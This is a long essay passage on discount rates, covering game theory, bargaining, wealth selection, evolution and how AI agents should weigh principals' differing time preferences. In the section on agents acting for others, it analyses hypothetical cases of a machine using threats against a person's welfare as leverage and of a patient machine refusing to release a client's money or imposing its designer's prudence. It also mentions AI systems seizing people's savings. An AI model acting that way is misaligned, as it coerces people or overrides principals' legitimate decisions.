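The γ in this condition is the agent's own discount factor multiplied by the chance of another round. An agent with a discount factor of 0.95 and a 50% chance of meeting its partner again has a γ of 0.475, so it should defect. If both players know which round is the last, even perfect patience does not help. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither can be rewarded for cooperating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

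Patience makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because two patient players who each expect the other to defect will keep defecting. Game theorists have proved that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any average payoffs, provided each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on it.

Language models do not reliably follow this theory, so their cooperation is weak evidence of how they discount. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tournaments with different chances of the game ending after each round. It reports that Google's Gemini models became less forgiving as this chance rose from 10% to 25%. After a round in which only the opponent had defected, they returned to cooperation 1.7% of the time instead of 3.4%. At 75%, they always defected. OpenAI's models became more forgiving, and at 75% they always cooperated.

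*CoopEval* (2026) found that the chance of further rounds made little difference to how much models cooperated in repeated games. Models that could see a record of other players' past behaviour cooperated more when further rounds were less likely. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, models that did not know when the game would end cooperated about 89% to 95% of the time through round 15. This could be because they were very patient or because they cooperated out of habit.

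### Patience in bargaining

A patient agent can also get a better deal in a negotiation, even if it never has to wait. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed two agents who take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money. An agent that refuses an offer makes the next one, but by then the money is worth less to both agents. Their discount factors from one offer to the next are γ₁ and γ₂.

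Let x be the share agent 1 keeps when it makes the offer, and y the share agent 2 keeps when it does. Agent 1 has to offer just enough to make agent 2 indifferent between accepting now and keeping y in the next round, so 1 − x = γ₂y. In the same way, 1 − y = γ₁x. Solving the two equations gives

x = (1 − γ₂)/(1 − γ₁γ₂)

If both factors are 0.9, agent 1 gets about 53%, more than half because it makes the first offer. If agent 1's factor is 0.99 and agent 2's is still 0.9, agent 1 gets about 92%. It would get about 91% even if agent 2 made the first offer. In every case the agents agree at once, because each can work out what the other would accept.

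The formula does not depend on why an agent discounts. A seller who urgently needs cash to pay a debt is in the same weak position as one who dislikes waiting. Someone who sends a program to negotiate might therefore want it to be more patient than they are, provided the other side can verify this. A secretly patient program would gain less, because the other side would start with a worse offer and the program would have to refuse it and wait.

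### When impatience protects an agent

A patient agent is easier to threaten because it cares more about later punishment. *Evolution of Impatience* (Levine, Modica and colleagues, 2015) shows this with a game between a farmer and a sheriff. The sheriff sees how patient the farmer is, invests in the means to punish, and demands a payment in wheat. The farmer decides how much to invest in the farm. After the harvest, the farmer either pays or refuses, and the sheriff punishes a refusal one period later.

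The punishment comes one period after the payment, so the farmer will pay at most γ times the damage the sheriff can do. If the sheriff can destroy 10 bushels, a farmer with a discount factor of 0.9 will pay up to 9, and one with a factor of 0.5 will pay up to 5. The sheriff also has less reason to invest in punishment if the farmer is impatient, which lowers the demand further.

Impatience also shrinks the harvest, because an impatient farmer invests less in the farm. Suppose that investing k bushels in the farm yields √k, and that investing the same amount in punishment can destroy 1.2 × √k. The sheriff is perfectly patient. A farmer with γ = 1 invests 0.25 bushels, harvests 0.5, and faces a demand for 0.72, which it can meet with other wheat. A farmer with γ = 0.5 invests 0.0625, harvests 0.25, and faces a demand for only 0.18.

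Without a sheriff, the impatient farmer ends up with 0.0625 bushels less than the patient one. With a sheriff, it saves 0.54 bushels in payments, far more than it loses on the harvest. The impatient farmer therefore does better on average if the chance of meeting a sheriff is above about 12%. This comparison adds up wheat without discounting, so above that chance the impatient farmer does better even by the patient farmer's standards.

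This works only if the sheriff knows that the farmer is impatient. A sheriff who could not tell would demand the same from everyone, and impatience would just lead the farmer to invest too little. Levine and colleagues contrast their game, in which the farmer faces a later punishment, with Rubinstein's, in which the patient side is stronger because it can wait for a reward.

Impatience is also a crude defence, because it makes the farmer ignore even threats that enforce useful agreements, such as the threat that keeps players cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. A commitment never to pay would protect the farmer without reducing the harvest, if the sheriff believed it. Levine and colleagues find that the group as a whole would do best with patient farmers and impatient sheriffs, because whatever a sheriff spends on punishment is wasted.

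An impatient agent can also demand a larger share in return for keeping an agreement. Levine and colleagues mention a similar explanation for how the oil cartel OPEC divides its profits. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent with γ = 0.4 would defect if it received 3 per round from cooperating, but it would cooperate if it received 3.4. A partner with a discount factor of at least 0.6 would do better to give up 0.4 of its own 3 each round than to let cooperation break down.

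### Saving to stay ahead

Competition can also make agents save more. Suppose two agents have £100 each, and on a known date they will divide assets worth £1,000 in proportion to their wealth. If one of them has an extra £1 on that date, its share rises from 50% to 101/201, which is worth about £2.49 more, or £3.49 including the extra pound. The agent would therefore give up £3 the day after the division to have £1 more the day before. It wants the earlier pound in order to save it, even though the trade looks like extreme impatience. If both agents save an extra pound, each still gets half and neither gains the £2.49.

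An economic model from 2025 applies this idea to households that expect AI to take over human work. When that happens, wages go to whoever controls the AI systems, and households with more capital control more of those systems. Households do not know when the change will come, but they expect it to raise economic growth from 1.8% to 30% a year.

The model uses two sets of forecasts for the arrival of such AI. If control of AI labour does not depend on wealth, the one-year interest rate starts at about 3% under both. If control is proportional to wealth, the rate starts at about 10% under one set and 16% under the other, and households save about 80% of output at first. Households require a high interest rate to lend, because lending means giving up capital that would count towards their share of AI labour. The extra saving also lowers what capital earns in production, so the interest rate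 rises above the return on capital.

All the households save equally, so none ends up controlling more AI labour than another. They would be better off if they could agree to save less. The rivalry doesn't change how much they care about later utility.

The size of the effect depends on the strong assumptions that the amount of labour to be divided is fixed, that wealth at a single moment decides who controls it, and that everyone believes the forecasts. Most households today do not seem to plan around such forecasts. If wealth did not affect control of AI, this reason for extra saving would disappear.

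### Should a civilisation wait for the universe to cool?

The strongest case for waiting comes from Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017). In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, they suggest that nobody has seen advanced alien civilisations because the aliens are waiting for the universe to get colder. They call this aestivation, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers.

The argument starts from the physical limit that erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. A computer can avoid most erasures, but it needs some to correct errors. The radiation that fills space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will level off at roughly 10⁻³⁰ times that temperature. Each unit of energy could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits.

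An agent that wants to do as much computing as possible should therefore value later energy more than energy now, which means a negative discount rate on energy. But the wait is so long that the gain averages only about five billionths of a percent a year. If the agent has a δ of even one billionth a year, it would do better to use its energy at once. Sandberg and colleagues point out that a civilisation could switch itself off and experience the wait as an instant. If it discounts by experienced time instead of calendar time, it would discount the later computing very little.

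A rival could take the energy while the agent waits. If the agent knows that the chance of this is constant and greater than about one in 20 billion per year, it should use the energy now. But if it is unsure of the risk, waiting can still look better. Even with only a one-in-a-million chance that nobody will ever take the energy, waiting multiplies the expected number of erasures by at least 10²⁴.

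Sandberg and colleagues expect that before a civilisation goes to sleep, it would expand to take control of resources, then leave machines to guard them against invaders and younger civilisations. An agent that plans to use resources late can therefore have good reason to acquire them early.

Two such civilisations might eventually meet at a border, probably with similar resources. Each could threaten to destroy its own resources if attacked, so an invader would gain nothing. The threat would not deter an enemy that wanted the resources destroyed, for example to prevent suffering that the other civilisation planned to create. In the very long run, the expansion of the universe would carry separate groups of galaxies out of each other's reach and make guards unnecessary.

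Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the claim that waiting brings such a large gain. Sandberg and colleagues assume that a civilisation must release the heat from its erasures into the background radiation. But today's universe is full of objects at different temperatures. An engine running between a hot object and a cold one can power the erasures, and the cold object can absorb the heat. This works until both reach the same temperature, and the number of bits erased by then does not depend on the background temperature.

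Once a civilisation has used up the temperature differences between its own objects, it can use spare matter to build a container around some of the background radiation. The trapped radiation is colder than the civilisation's other stores, so an engine can run between the two immediately. Each new container takes more matter, so waiting for a colder background would help only after the civilisation controlled all the matter it could reach and had used up every such difference. Bennett and colleagues therefore conclude that the cooling of the background gives a civilisation an additional incentive to control as much matter as possible.

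If Bennett and colleagues are right, a civilisation with δ = 0 and secure supplies has no reason to wait for the universe to cool, though it may still compute slowly because faster computing wastes more energy. A civilisation that cannot secure its supplies should use them before a rival does, because waiting would gain it too little to justify the risk.

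## Which discount rates survive when agents compete?

Over long periods, competition also changes which agents own the most, because patient agents save more and their wealth tends to grow faster. They therefore come to make a larger share of decisions about resources.

The effect is easiest to see in agents that live off invested wealth and have logarithmic utility. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, show that such an agent consumes a fraction 1 − γ of its wealth each period and invests the rest. If it consumes continuously, it spends its wealth at its discount rate, so an agent with a δ of 1% consumes 1% of its wealth a year and one with a δ of 5% consumes 5%. If both earn the same return r, their fortunes grow at r − 1% and r − 5%. If they start level, the ratio between them after a century is

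e^((0.05 − 0.01) × 100) = e⁴, or about 55

The rate of return doesn't affect how quickly the ratio between the two agents' wealth changes. At a 5% annual return, the patient agent ends up 55 times as rich as it began and the other stays where it was. At 3%, the patient agent becomes about seven times as rich and the other loses 86% of its wealth. If the impatient agent had started ten times as rich, the patient one would have overtaken it in about 58 years. Smaller differences in patience take much longer to matter. Agents with discount rates of 1% and 1.01% would need 40,000 years to grow as far apart.

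### Ramsey's conjecture

Ramsey ended his 1928 article by guessing that this would divide society into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence ...". The economist Robert Becker proved a version of this in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980), for households that earn wages and cannot borrow. Mitra and Sorger explain in *On Ramsey's conjecture* (2013) that Becker's economy has exactly one equilibrium in which nothing changes over time. In it, the most patient household owns all the capital, and every other household consumes exactly its wages.

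This happens because extra capital earns less when the number of workers is fixed. Suppose three households have a δ of 1%, 3% and 5%, and capital earns 4%. The first two save, which adds capital and lowers the return. Once the return falls below 3%, the second household starts spending its savings, as the third has done all along. The return settles at 1%, where the first household keeps its capital constant. The other two would like to borrow at that rate, but nobody will lend to them.

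The ban on borrowing protects less patient households. In 1982 the economist Truman Bewley studied households that can trade freely, including by selling claims to their future wages. He proved that after some finite time, all but the most patient households consume nothing.

Becker did not show that an economy would reach the equilibrium he described. Mitra and Sorger prove that it does if time is continuous. The most patient household then owns everything after some finite time, whatever each household owned at the start. If time passes in separate periods, the economy may fluctuate forever, and economists have constructed a case in which the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital.

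### Patience and accurate beliefs

A patient agent can still lose its money through bad judgement. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley study markets in which traders can bet on every possible event. They prove that only discount factors and beliefs determine who survives. In the simplest case, each trader has a survival index:

ln γ − I

where I measures the distance between the trader's beliefs and the true probabilities. Any trader whose index is below the highest one eventually consumes almost nothing.

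For example, suppose traders bet once a year on a fair coin. A trader with logarithmic utility splits its savings between heads and tails according to how likely it thinks each is. If it gives heads a 70% chance and the market offers fair odds, heads multiplies its savings by 1.4 and tails by 0.6, ignoring interest. After one heads and one tails, it has 84% of what it started with. It loses about 8.7% a year this way, as much as it would lose by having a discount rate 8.7 percentage points higher.

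| Trader | Discount rate | Believed chance of heads | Yearly cost of the error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 70% | 8.7% | 9.7% |
| B | 1% | 60% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| C | 5% | 50% | 0% | 5.0% |

Trader B has the lowest total and ends up with nearly all the wealth. Trader C knows the true odds, but B's patience makes up for its mistake about them. Market prices then imply a 60% chance of heads. Without B, C would outlast A.

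Blume and Easley warn that their results may fail if the economy grows too fast, and the Ramsey rule shows why. Under this rule, an agent's consumption grows at (r − δ)/η, where r is the return on wealth, δ is the rate at which the agent discounts utility, and η is how quickly its marginal utility falls as it consumes more. With a return of 5%, an agent with δ = 1% and η = 4 increases its consumption by 1% a year, while an agent with δ = 2% and η = 1 increases it by 3%. The second agent cares less about later utility but eventually owns far more, because its marginal utility falls more slowly as it gets richer. Their results also require that traders can bet on every possible outcome. Where they cannot, the shape of a trader's utility function can affect its survival.

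### What can stop the patient from winning

Both agents in the first example earned the same return. If the agent with a δ of 5% earned 10% while the other still earned 5%, its wealth would grow faster, at 5% a year against 4%. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, points out that something similar happened in the industrial revolution. Industrialists started with much less than the landowners but soon overtook them because factories earned more than land.

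The patient agent also needs secure property. If it faces a 5% chance each year of losing everything to theft, it should discount at 6% in total. It will then spend faster than an agent with a δ of 5% whose property is safe.

Governments can close the gap too. A 4% annual tax on the patient agent's wealth alone would make the two fortunes grow at the same rate. So would a rule that everyone must spend at least 5% of their wealth each year, as US law already requires of many foundations. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, considers both kinds of measure. A flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared out equally, would not be enough. It taxes consumption at the same rate at every date, so it gives nobody a reason to save less, and the savers still end up with the capital.

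Until now, large fortunes have also broken up after their owners died. In a 2026 interview by Patel, Trammell says that some people have always wanted to accumulate wealth without limit, but their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it.

### What natural selection favours

Unlike markets, which favour agents whose wealth grows, natural selection favours organisms whose descendants multiply. In 1990 the economists Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart concluded that selection favours the saving rate that gives every generation the highest consumption it can sustain, and that the matching discount rate equals the population's long-run growth rate (summarised in Collins 2013, *Natural selection and saving*). From European population growth since 1500, they estimated that discount rate at between zero and a few per cent a year.

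Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, add the death rate. A short derivation comes from Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*. Suppose an animal can breed at age one and, if it survives with probability p, again at age two. It has resources i to divide between the two years. If it uses x in the first year, it has u(x) offspring then and u(i − x) in the second. If the population multiplies by λ each year, then

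λ = u(x) + (p/λ) × u(i − x)

The second term is smaller because some parents die before breeding again, and because the survivors belong to an earlier, smaller generation. Selection favours the x that gives the highest λ, where a small change in x leaves λ unchanged, so u′(x) = (p/λ) × u′(i − x). An agent would make the same choice if it wanted as many offspring as possible and discounted later ones by a factor of p/λ. If each year the population grows by 2% and 3% of parents die, this factor is 0.97/1.02, or about 0.95. The discount rate is then about 5%, the sum of the growth and death rates.

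Selection does not push this rate to zero. Offspring born this year can have offspring of their own next year, so an animal that waits too long to breed leaves fewer descendants than one that breeds sooner.

The theory predicts lower discount rates than the 12% to 20% a year that some studies find in people today. Robson and Samuelson cite yearly death rates among hunter-gatherers of about 1% at age ten and 4% at age sixty, and the human population hardly grew over most of its history.

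Part of the gap may come from disasters that strike everyone at once. Suppose a population grows by 3% in ordinary years, when 2% of its members die, but about once a century an epidemic kills 95% of them. Its average growth is then roughly zero and its average death rate about 3%, so the simple sum gives a discount rate of 3%. But the epidemic kills the same share of every family, whether its members bred early or late, so the families' relative sizes depend on the ordinary years, in which the selected rate is 3% + 2% = 5%. Robson and Samuelson prove that shared risk raises the rate in this way whenever the risk affects all ages equally. If the risk affects some ages more than others, the rate can change with age, but people would still keep to their plans because the rate depends on age and not on delay.

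The anthropologist Alan Rogers, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), derived a discount rate from kinship instead. A mother can use some resources now or invest them for her daughter, who will reach the mother's current age a generation later. The daughter carries half of her mother's genes, so the investment must double by then to be worth making. This gives a discount rate of ln 2 per generation, or about 2% a year. Rogers also predicted that young adults would discount more steeply than their elders.

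Robson and colleagues find several problems with this argument. If the mother is 25 when her daughter is born, the resources must double in 25 years, which implies a rate of 2.8% a year. If she is 30, the same argument gives 2.3%, and they cannot both be the market rate. In Robson and colleagues' own model, sexual reproduction may even make parents more patient. Because each child carries only half of a parent's genes, parents put more into their own survival, and longer lives give them more reason to wait.

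### Why the two kinds of selection give different answers

Markets seem to favour the lowest discount rate, while natural selection favours one well above zero. The rates differ because agents in the market models discount the utility of consumption, and whatever they consume stops growing, whereas parents in the biological models discount offspring, which go on to multiply.

The discounting that natural selection favours is therefore largely derived, like that of the theorem-proving program, for which computers were more useful early because they would multiply. An animal that discounts this way may simply feel impatient.

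Markets can also select only among existing agents. If the most patient household in Becker's economy has a δ of 3%, the return settles at 3%.

Selection can also be slow. In *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate*, Stefanski and Trew (2020) start from estimates that real interest rates fell from about 12% in the fourteenth century to just over 1% today. They argue that patient people had more children, who inherited their patience. Their model reproduces most of the fall, but the most patient families take millennia to dominate. The direct evidence that patient people have more children is a German survey in which people rated their own patience, which is weak support for a claim about eight centuries.

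### Agents that can be copied

A program's exact copy shares all of its goals, so Rogers's reason for discounting disappears. But population growth can matter far more for programs than for people. Suppose the number of copies doubles every year, even though operators shut down 20% of the existing ones. By the formula p/λ, a new copy next year is worth 0.8/2 = 0.4 of a new copy now. Once the copies fill all the available computers and the number of copies stops growing, the factor rises to 0.8.

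In *Re: Evolved Preferences*, a message to an online discussion list, the economist Robin Hanson (1997) drew a similar conclusion about immortal beings that reproduce by cloning. Science fiction often portrays them as patient and cautious. Hanson pointed out that the evolutionary models also predict they would grow as fast as possible.

This kind of selection occurs only when agents control their own copying. Companies currently decide how many copies of a model to run, and they run more when customers pay for its work. So a model with a δ of 5% can spread faster than one with a δ of zero if it writes better software.

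Markets can select among agents by their wealth only if the agents own something. Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose changing the law so that AI systems can make contracts and hold property, as corporations do. Until the law changes, markets will mostly select among the people, firms and trusts that own AI systems. A trust could still instruct an AI manager to save for centuries.

Trammell considers what would happen if machines could do all work. In Becker's economy, new capital earned less because there were too few workers to use it. If robots did the work, the return could stay high, so the patient could keep growing richer. The impatient would have no wages to live on. Trammell expects nearly all wealth to go eventually to owners who start out richest, save the most, take the right amount of risk, and can bind themselves and their heirs to this plan. AI may make such commitments easier.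 Requiring foundations to spend 5% of their assets a year would hardly slow their growth if they earned 30%.

The Kelly rule gives the right amount of risk by maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. Suppose an agent can bet repeatedly at even odds on a coin that it knows lands heads 60% of the time. Under the rule, it stakes 20% of its wealth each time, and its wealth grows by about 2% per bet in the long run. If it staked half its wealth each time, it would lose about 3% per bet despite the favourable odds, and would eventually be ruined even if it were very patient.

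Economists disagree about whether the return would stay high. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, argues that AI shifts income towards owners who save a lot, which lowers the interest rate over time. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that compete to save for a share of AI labour. None gains a larger share than the others, because they all save equally. If some households were more patient, they would gain a larger share.

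Redistribution could protect impatient people. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* describes proposals to pay everyone a basic income and limit how much they can borrow against it. The payments would support impatient people as wages do in Becker's economy, and the limit would stop them from selling their future income, which Bewley's households could do.

*Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell's essay, questions whether people would go on owning the capital. Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that they might if AI systems owned property too, because a system that helped to seize people's savings would have to worry that its own would be next. He adds in an interview with Filan (2026), *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, that AI systems do not age but may become obsolete, and would then live off their savings. That gives them a reason to save and to protect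 owners who no longer work. Assadi accepts that the argument fails if one system becomes far more powerful than everyone else, since it would have nobody to fear. It would also fail if AI systems could coordinate well enough not to need property rights.

### Is survival a reason to adopt a rate?

In the first example, the patient agent ends up 55 times as rich, but the impatient one has made no mistake by its own standards. If each starts with 100 units and earns 5% a year, the impatient agent consumes 5 units a year forever. If it copied the patient agent, it would consume only 1 unit in the first year and not reach 5 for 40 years. With its δ of 5%, the impatient agent would value that plan only as highly as a steady 2.2 units a year. The patient agent, with its δ of 1%, would value the same plan as highly as a steady 55 units a year.

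The evolved rate is an even stranger standard. On Hansson and Stuart's account, evolution would make people want to save less for their descendants when the population grows faster. That may be true, but a higher birth rate does not make a grandchild's happiness matter less. Selection can also favour impatience for reasons unrelated to value, as when impatience protected the farmer from the sheriff's threats.

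Survival matters more to an agent that already cares about the distant future. *Should we expect the future to be good* examines the AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument that the people who care most about the future will have the most influence over it. But they may care about it for different reasons. One person might save to help later generations, and another, in Trammell's example, to fill the universe with monuments to himself. An altruist who spends everything now leaves later decisions to whoever saved. That is a reason to save some resources, though the altruist must weigh it against the good the money could do today.

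An impatient agent has little reason of this kind to change its rate. With a δ of 5%, about 87% of the total weight falls within the first 40 years, and the patient plan would not let the agent consume more than it does now until after that.

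## Whose discount rate should an agent use when it acts for others?

An agent that manages someone else's savings does not need a time preference of its own. It can learn how the client weighs sooner benefits against later ones, then choose as the client would. Tim Tyler, who thought that nearly all discounting in machines should be instrumental, called this a "moral mirror". If the client prefers £100 now to £110 next year, the agent takes the £100. If the client later becomes more patient, the agent chooses differently, although its goal has not changed.

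Tyler's opponent in that argument, Perplexed, thought a mismatch in either direction would give a machine leverage over people. For example, a machine might care about a person's welfare with a yearly discount factor of 0.9, while the person's own factor is 0.99. The machine could threaten to destroy 10 units of the person's welfare in twenty years unless it gets something it wants. That loss is worth 8.2 units today to the person but only 1.2 to the machine. If the factors are swapped, the machine could instead threaten to delay a 10-unit benefit by twenty years. The person would then lose 8.8 units and the machine only 1.8. If the two factors are equal, the machine would lose as much as the person by carrying out either threat.

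These threats make sense only for a machine that has some goal besides the person's welfare. Tyler replied that such a machine, if it were more powerful than people, would probably get its way whatever its discount rate, so its designers should worry about its goals first. That seems right for a very powerful machine, but a mismatch in discount rates can cause trouble even when the machine's only goal is the client's welfare. If the machine is patient, it may refuse to release money the client wants to spend today, because at its discount rate the client would be better off saving.

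### What a person's choices reveal

To copy a person's discount rate, an agent first has to find out what it is. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer someone's goals from their behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys this work and a parallel literature in economics. Both face the problem that many combinations of what a person finds rewarding, what they believe and how steeply they discount lead to the same behaviour. Someone who runs every morning may care a great deal about being healthy at seventy, or may just like running.

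More data of the same kind does not reveal the person's discount factor. Suppose a person runs on 80% of mornings and stays in bed on the rest. In the standard model, people usually pick the option they value more, but small random influences sometimes change the choice. A reward of ln 0.8 for running and ln 0.2 for staying in bed then reproduces the behaviour exactly. With these rewards, the expected value of every future morning, including the random influences, is zero. The discount factor multiplies zero, so a factor of 0.99 fits the data as well as a factor of 0.

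Researchers therefore often assume a discount factor. They can sometimes estimate it if they assume that people's beliefs are accurate and put certain restrictions on the rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) instead uses observations of several people who share a goal but differ in patience. Because a single set of rewards has to explain everyone's behavior, in many applications this is enough to recover both the rewards and each person's discount factor. But two clients of a pension fund may well have different goals as well as different levels of patience, and the method assumes that the goal is shared.

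Skalse and Abate prove that an assistant generally cannot learn what a person values from the person's behaviour and then pursue it more patiently than the person does, even with unlimited data and knowledge of the person's discount function. If the two discount the first step of delay differently, then in almost any task of limited length, some other set of rewards fits the person's behaviour equally well but would lead the assistant to make different choices.

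Their example of the person who buys a gym membership and then goes home can show how. In the original story, the membership, exercise and later benefit had utilities of −1, −16 and 30. In a second story, a person with the same discount weights enjoys owning the membership (1), mildly dislikes exercise (−1) and would get no later benefit. In both stories, buying is worth 1 if the person does not foresee the change of mind, and exercising at the next step is worth −1. An assistant that ignored delay would favor exercise in the original story, where the total would be 13, but not in the second, where exercise would lower the total from 1 to 0.

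### The rate a person would endorse

Even an assistant that knows a person's preferences may have to choose between them. For example, a person may want on Monday to exercise the next day, but on Tuesday want to stay at home. An assistant that always follows the person's current preference will book an exercise class and then cancel it, while one that keeps to Monday's plan will override what the person wants on Tuesday.

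In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) writes that if people disagree about probabilities, a designer can give the agent the best available estimates and work with the "ideal" preferences people would have if they accepted those estimates. Pitis asks whether there is also an objective time preference that could replace the ones people express, but leaves the question open.

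Suppose a client discounts a pension at 5% a year only because they fear the fund will fail, and an AI assistant knows that the risk is 1% a year. The assistant serves the client better by using 1%. But if the 5% is pure time preference, the client has made no factual mistake for the assistant to correct. The client may still disown the preference on reflection, and an advance request to be held to a plan is good evidence that they do. Without such evidence, an assistant that uses a lower rate is imposing its designer's idea of prudence.

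### Two patient plans that add up to procrastination

Many agents will serve several principals, or one principal with several aims. Pitis begins with an agent that can either work or play each day. Play has a reward of 0.5 and a daily discount factor of 0.5, because its pleasure is mostly about today. Work has a reward of 0.3 and a factor of 0.9. The agent values each plan by adding the discounted rewards from both.

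| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. The next day, the same calculation gives the same answer, so the agent plays every day, which is the worst plan in the table. Pitis calls this the Procrastinator's Peril. Each aim discounts exponentially and would be consistent on its own.

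Pitis proves that no cleverer way of combining the aims avoids the problem, as long as the agent's preferences depend only on its present situation. If the principals' discount factors can differ, no agent can meet all of these conditions:

- The agent and every principal rank gambles by expected utility.
- The agent and every principal rank tomorrow's options today as they will rank them tomorrow.
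- If every principal is indifferent between two plans, so is the agent.
- The method works for any preferences the principals may have, and each principal's preferences make a difference.

The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that the conditions on gambles and indifference leave only one way to combine preferences, a weighted sum of the principals' utilities. Suppose the principals are Alice and Bob, with discount factors γ_A and γ_B and weights w_A and w_B. Take two plans for tomorrow that Alice likes equally, but one of which Bob will prefer by d units tomorrow. Today Bob prefers that plan by γ_B × d, so the agent prefers it by w_B × γ_B × d. Tomorrow the agent will prefer it by w_B × d. If the agent is consistent, its preference today is tomorrow's multiplied by its own discount factor γ, or γ × w_B × d. This must equal w_B × γ_B × d, so γ = γ_B. The same argument with two plans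 that Bob likes equally gives γ = γ_A. Both can hold only if Alice and Bob discount at the same rate.

The proof keeps the weights fixed. An agent with a memory can change them, and Pitis shows that it stays consistent if it multiplies each principal's weight by that principal's discount factor at every step. It has to remember only the current weight for each principal. After one day of play, the procrastinator would give play a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Playing again before starting work is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, and starting at once is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent starts.

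### Who gets their way

The changing weights favour whoever is most patient. After ten days, play has about 0.3% of the weight of work. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) studies what this means for an AI agent with several principals. In its example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can expand it once. In the year they expand, each pays $1 million and earns nothing, and in every later year each earns $6 million. Alice's yearly discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. The table gives discounted values in millions of dollars.

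| Plan | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand at once | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| Wait one year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| Wait two years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| Wait three years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never expand | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

The agent should wait two years and then expand. If it restarts the calculation each year, it will always choose to wait two more years, so it never expands and Bob gets exactly what he wanted. If it counts the years and keeps to the plan, Alice's preference prevails from the third year onwards. Bahmani and colleagues prove that such an agent needs no memory beyond a counter, however many principals it has. They also prove that after enough steps it should follow the most patient principal's plan and use the others' preferences only to break ties. An agent without a counter could expand with a 25% chance each year, but its expected total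 would be only 13.67.

Bob's weight shrinks because he cared little about later years when the agent made the plan. In return, he got two years of income without the cost of expansion. The exchange may look unfair to Bob, but whether it is depends on whether benefits people have already enjoyed should count.

### Must a group be inconsistent?

Economists found the same problem in households and committees. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) gives an example in which Constantine has a daily discount factor of 0.5 and Patience has one of 0.8. They can share an experience that gives each of them 10 units of utility today or 15 tomorrow. Their total discounted utility is 20 for today and 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5 for tomorrow, so they choose today. If both options are delayed by a day, the totals are 13 and 13.35, and they choose the later one.

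A larger group can reproduce hyperbolic discounting exactly. If discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a benefit after t periods is the integral of γᵗ from 0 to 1, which is 1/(1 + t). The mathematics is the same as for Sozou's agent with an unknown hazard rate.

Jackson and Yariv prove that, when members of a group have different discount factors, any well-behaved collective utility function that respects unanimous preferences must either be inconsistent or follow a single member. Voting does not solve the problem. Suppose three people with yearly discount factors of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 vote on three projects that give everyone the following utilities.

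| Project | Now | In one year | In two years | Value at 0.2 | Value at 0.5 | Value at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39 | 0 | 100 | 43 | 64 | 103 |
| B | 16 | 100 | 0 | 36 | 66 | 96 |
| C | 0 | 130 | 0 | 26 | 65 | 104 |

When three people with different discount factors vote on plans A, B and C, A may beat B by two votes to one, while B beats C and C beats A. An agent that followed the majority could then keep switching plans, and the preferences of the voter with the middle discount factor would not decide the result. Jackson and Yariv show that such cycles are hard to avoid unless the group has very few plans to choose from.

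Their theorem does not rule out Pitis's solution, because they define consistency more strictly. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, point out that this stricter definition combines two of Halevy's three conditions, stationarity and invariance. A group whose members have different discount factors cannot have stationary preferences unless one member dictates. It can still keep to its plans if it gives up invariance, the requirement that it judge the future in the same way at every date. Millner and Heal derive the same shrinking weights as Pitis and prove that no other weights make a weighted sum consistent.

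The distinction also affects what experiments show. In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014), volunteers chose payments for groups whose members had different discount factors. Three quarters favoured the present more strongly when the earlier payment was immediate, and fewer than 2% were consistent by the paper's definition. Millner and Heal object that the volunteers made only one-off choices, so none had the chance to abandon a plan.

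Millner and Heal defend the shrinking weights with a story about twins, Ada, who is impatient, and Bertha, who is patient. They inherit a fortune on their sixtieth birthday, and a planner gives each of them half. Suppose each half is £100,000 and earns no interest, and Ada spends what she has left at a rate of 10% a year and Bertha at 1%. After ten years Ada has about £37,000 and Bertha about £90,000. A consistent planner lets each keep what she has. A planner with fixed weights considers only the future, treats the sisters' claims as equal, and takes about £27,000 from Bertha to give to Ada. Most people would find that unfair, and if Bertha had expected it, she would have had a reason to spend faster.

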